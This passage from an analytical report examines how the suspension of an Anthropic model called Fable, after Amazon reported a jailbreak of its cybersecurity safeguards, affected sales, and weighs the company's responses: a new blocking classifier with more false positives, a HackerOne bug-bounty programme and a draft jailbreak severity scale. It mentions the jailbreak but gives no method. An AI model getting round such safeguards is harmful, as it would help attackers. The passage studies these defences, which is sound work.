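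Fable's price limited its use even when customers could buy it. Inc. Russia gives the list price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In the month after its return, Fable accounted for 6% of Anthropic's business tokens and 11.4% of spending on the company's models. Ramp attributes these low figures to price, because GPT-5.6 Sol cost about half as much and performed nearly as well.

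These figures allow a rough check on the OpenRouter result. If Fable had also made up 6% of Anthropic's traffic there, it would have had about 1.2% of all tokens in the week of its release. Even if all its users had gone to competitors, Anthropic would have lost 1.2 points, not 3.1. That share may have been higher than 6% in the excitement of the launch, but some of Fable's users certainly went to other Claude models, so 1.2 points is a generous estimate.

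Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks. Inc. Russia reports that this applied even to companies whose earlier contracts allowed no storage. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy had "real costs" for its relations with customers. A business that cannot let a supplier store its data would have avoided Fable even without the suspension, and would still avoid it now. The policy is a defense against attacks, but it predates Amazon's report.

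After Fable returned, Anthropic included it in subscriptions only until 7 July, and only for up to half of a customer's weekly allowance. From 7 July, subscribers had to buy credits to use it. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that some developers on the forum Hacker News called this a bait and switch. It also found that by 2 July, criticism of Anthropic's business strategy had overtaken anger at the government. Slow sales in July could therefore reflect the new terms as much as any loss of trust.

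The suspension may have longer-term effects that do not yet show in market shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar orders could follow and could harm its reputation with customers. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning is not evidence that customers have left. But it identifies a risk that Windows users never had to consider, which is that a company that depends on one American model can now lose it within hours for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Paying for a second vendor insures against that, and would increase the variety of models in use even if nobody stopped using Claude.

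### New safeguards and their cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the answers that get through may contain some information but not enough to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

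The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many, but even a small increase can affect far more legitimate users than attackers. Suppose a million coding requests include 100 that use the bypass, and the new classifier stops 99 of them. If it also raises the share of harmless requests that Fable blocks from 1% to 2%, about 10,000 more harmless requests are blocked, or roughly 100 for every bypass it stops.

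Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user when it does. Someone who pays for Fable then gets a weaker model's answer on a task they probably chose Fable for because it is more capable. Bacteria that resist phages often face a similar trade-off. In the first section's two-type model, this drop in quality would reduce the leader's growth advantage $s$. A jailbreak can therefore drive away some users even if it harms none of them, because the fix makes the product worse. Anthropic says it will keep refining the classifier, so the effect may be temporary.

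Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, where security researchers report flaws to companies, to collect reports of potential jailbreaks of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. It promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and began setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. Small developers would find such measures harder to afford. If governments come to expect them from every developer, the response to an attack on one of the largest could harm its smaller rivals more than the attack itself harmed that developer.

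Finally, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much capability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's test of eight models is right, Amazon's bypass would score low for added capability, and a government using the scale would have had little reason to take Fable off the market.

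On this scale, however, the same jailbreak technique could score higher on a model that is well ahead of its competitors than on one that trails them, because jailbreaking a trailing model adds little to what attackers can already do. The leading model's score would fall as competitors caught up. A government that acted on these scores would put the most pressure on the model with the largest lead in dangerous capabilities, even if few people used it.
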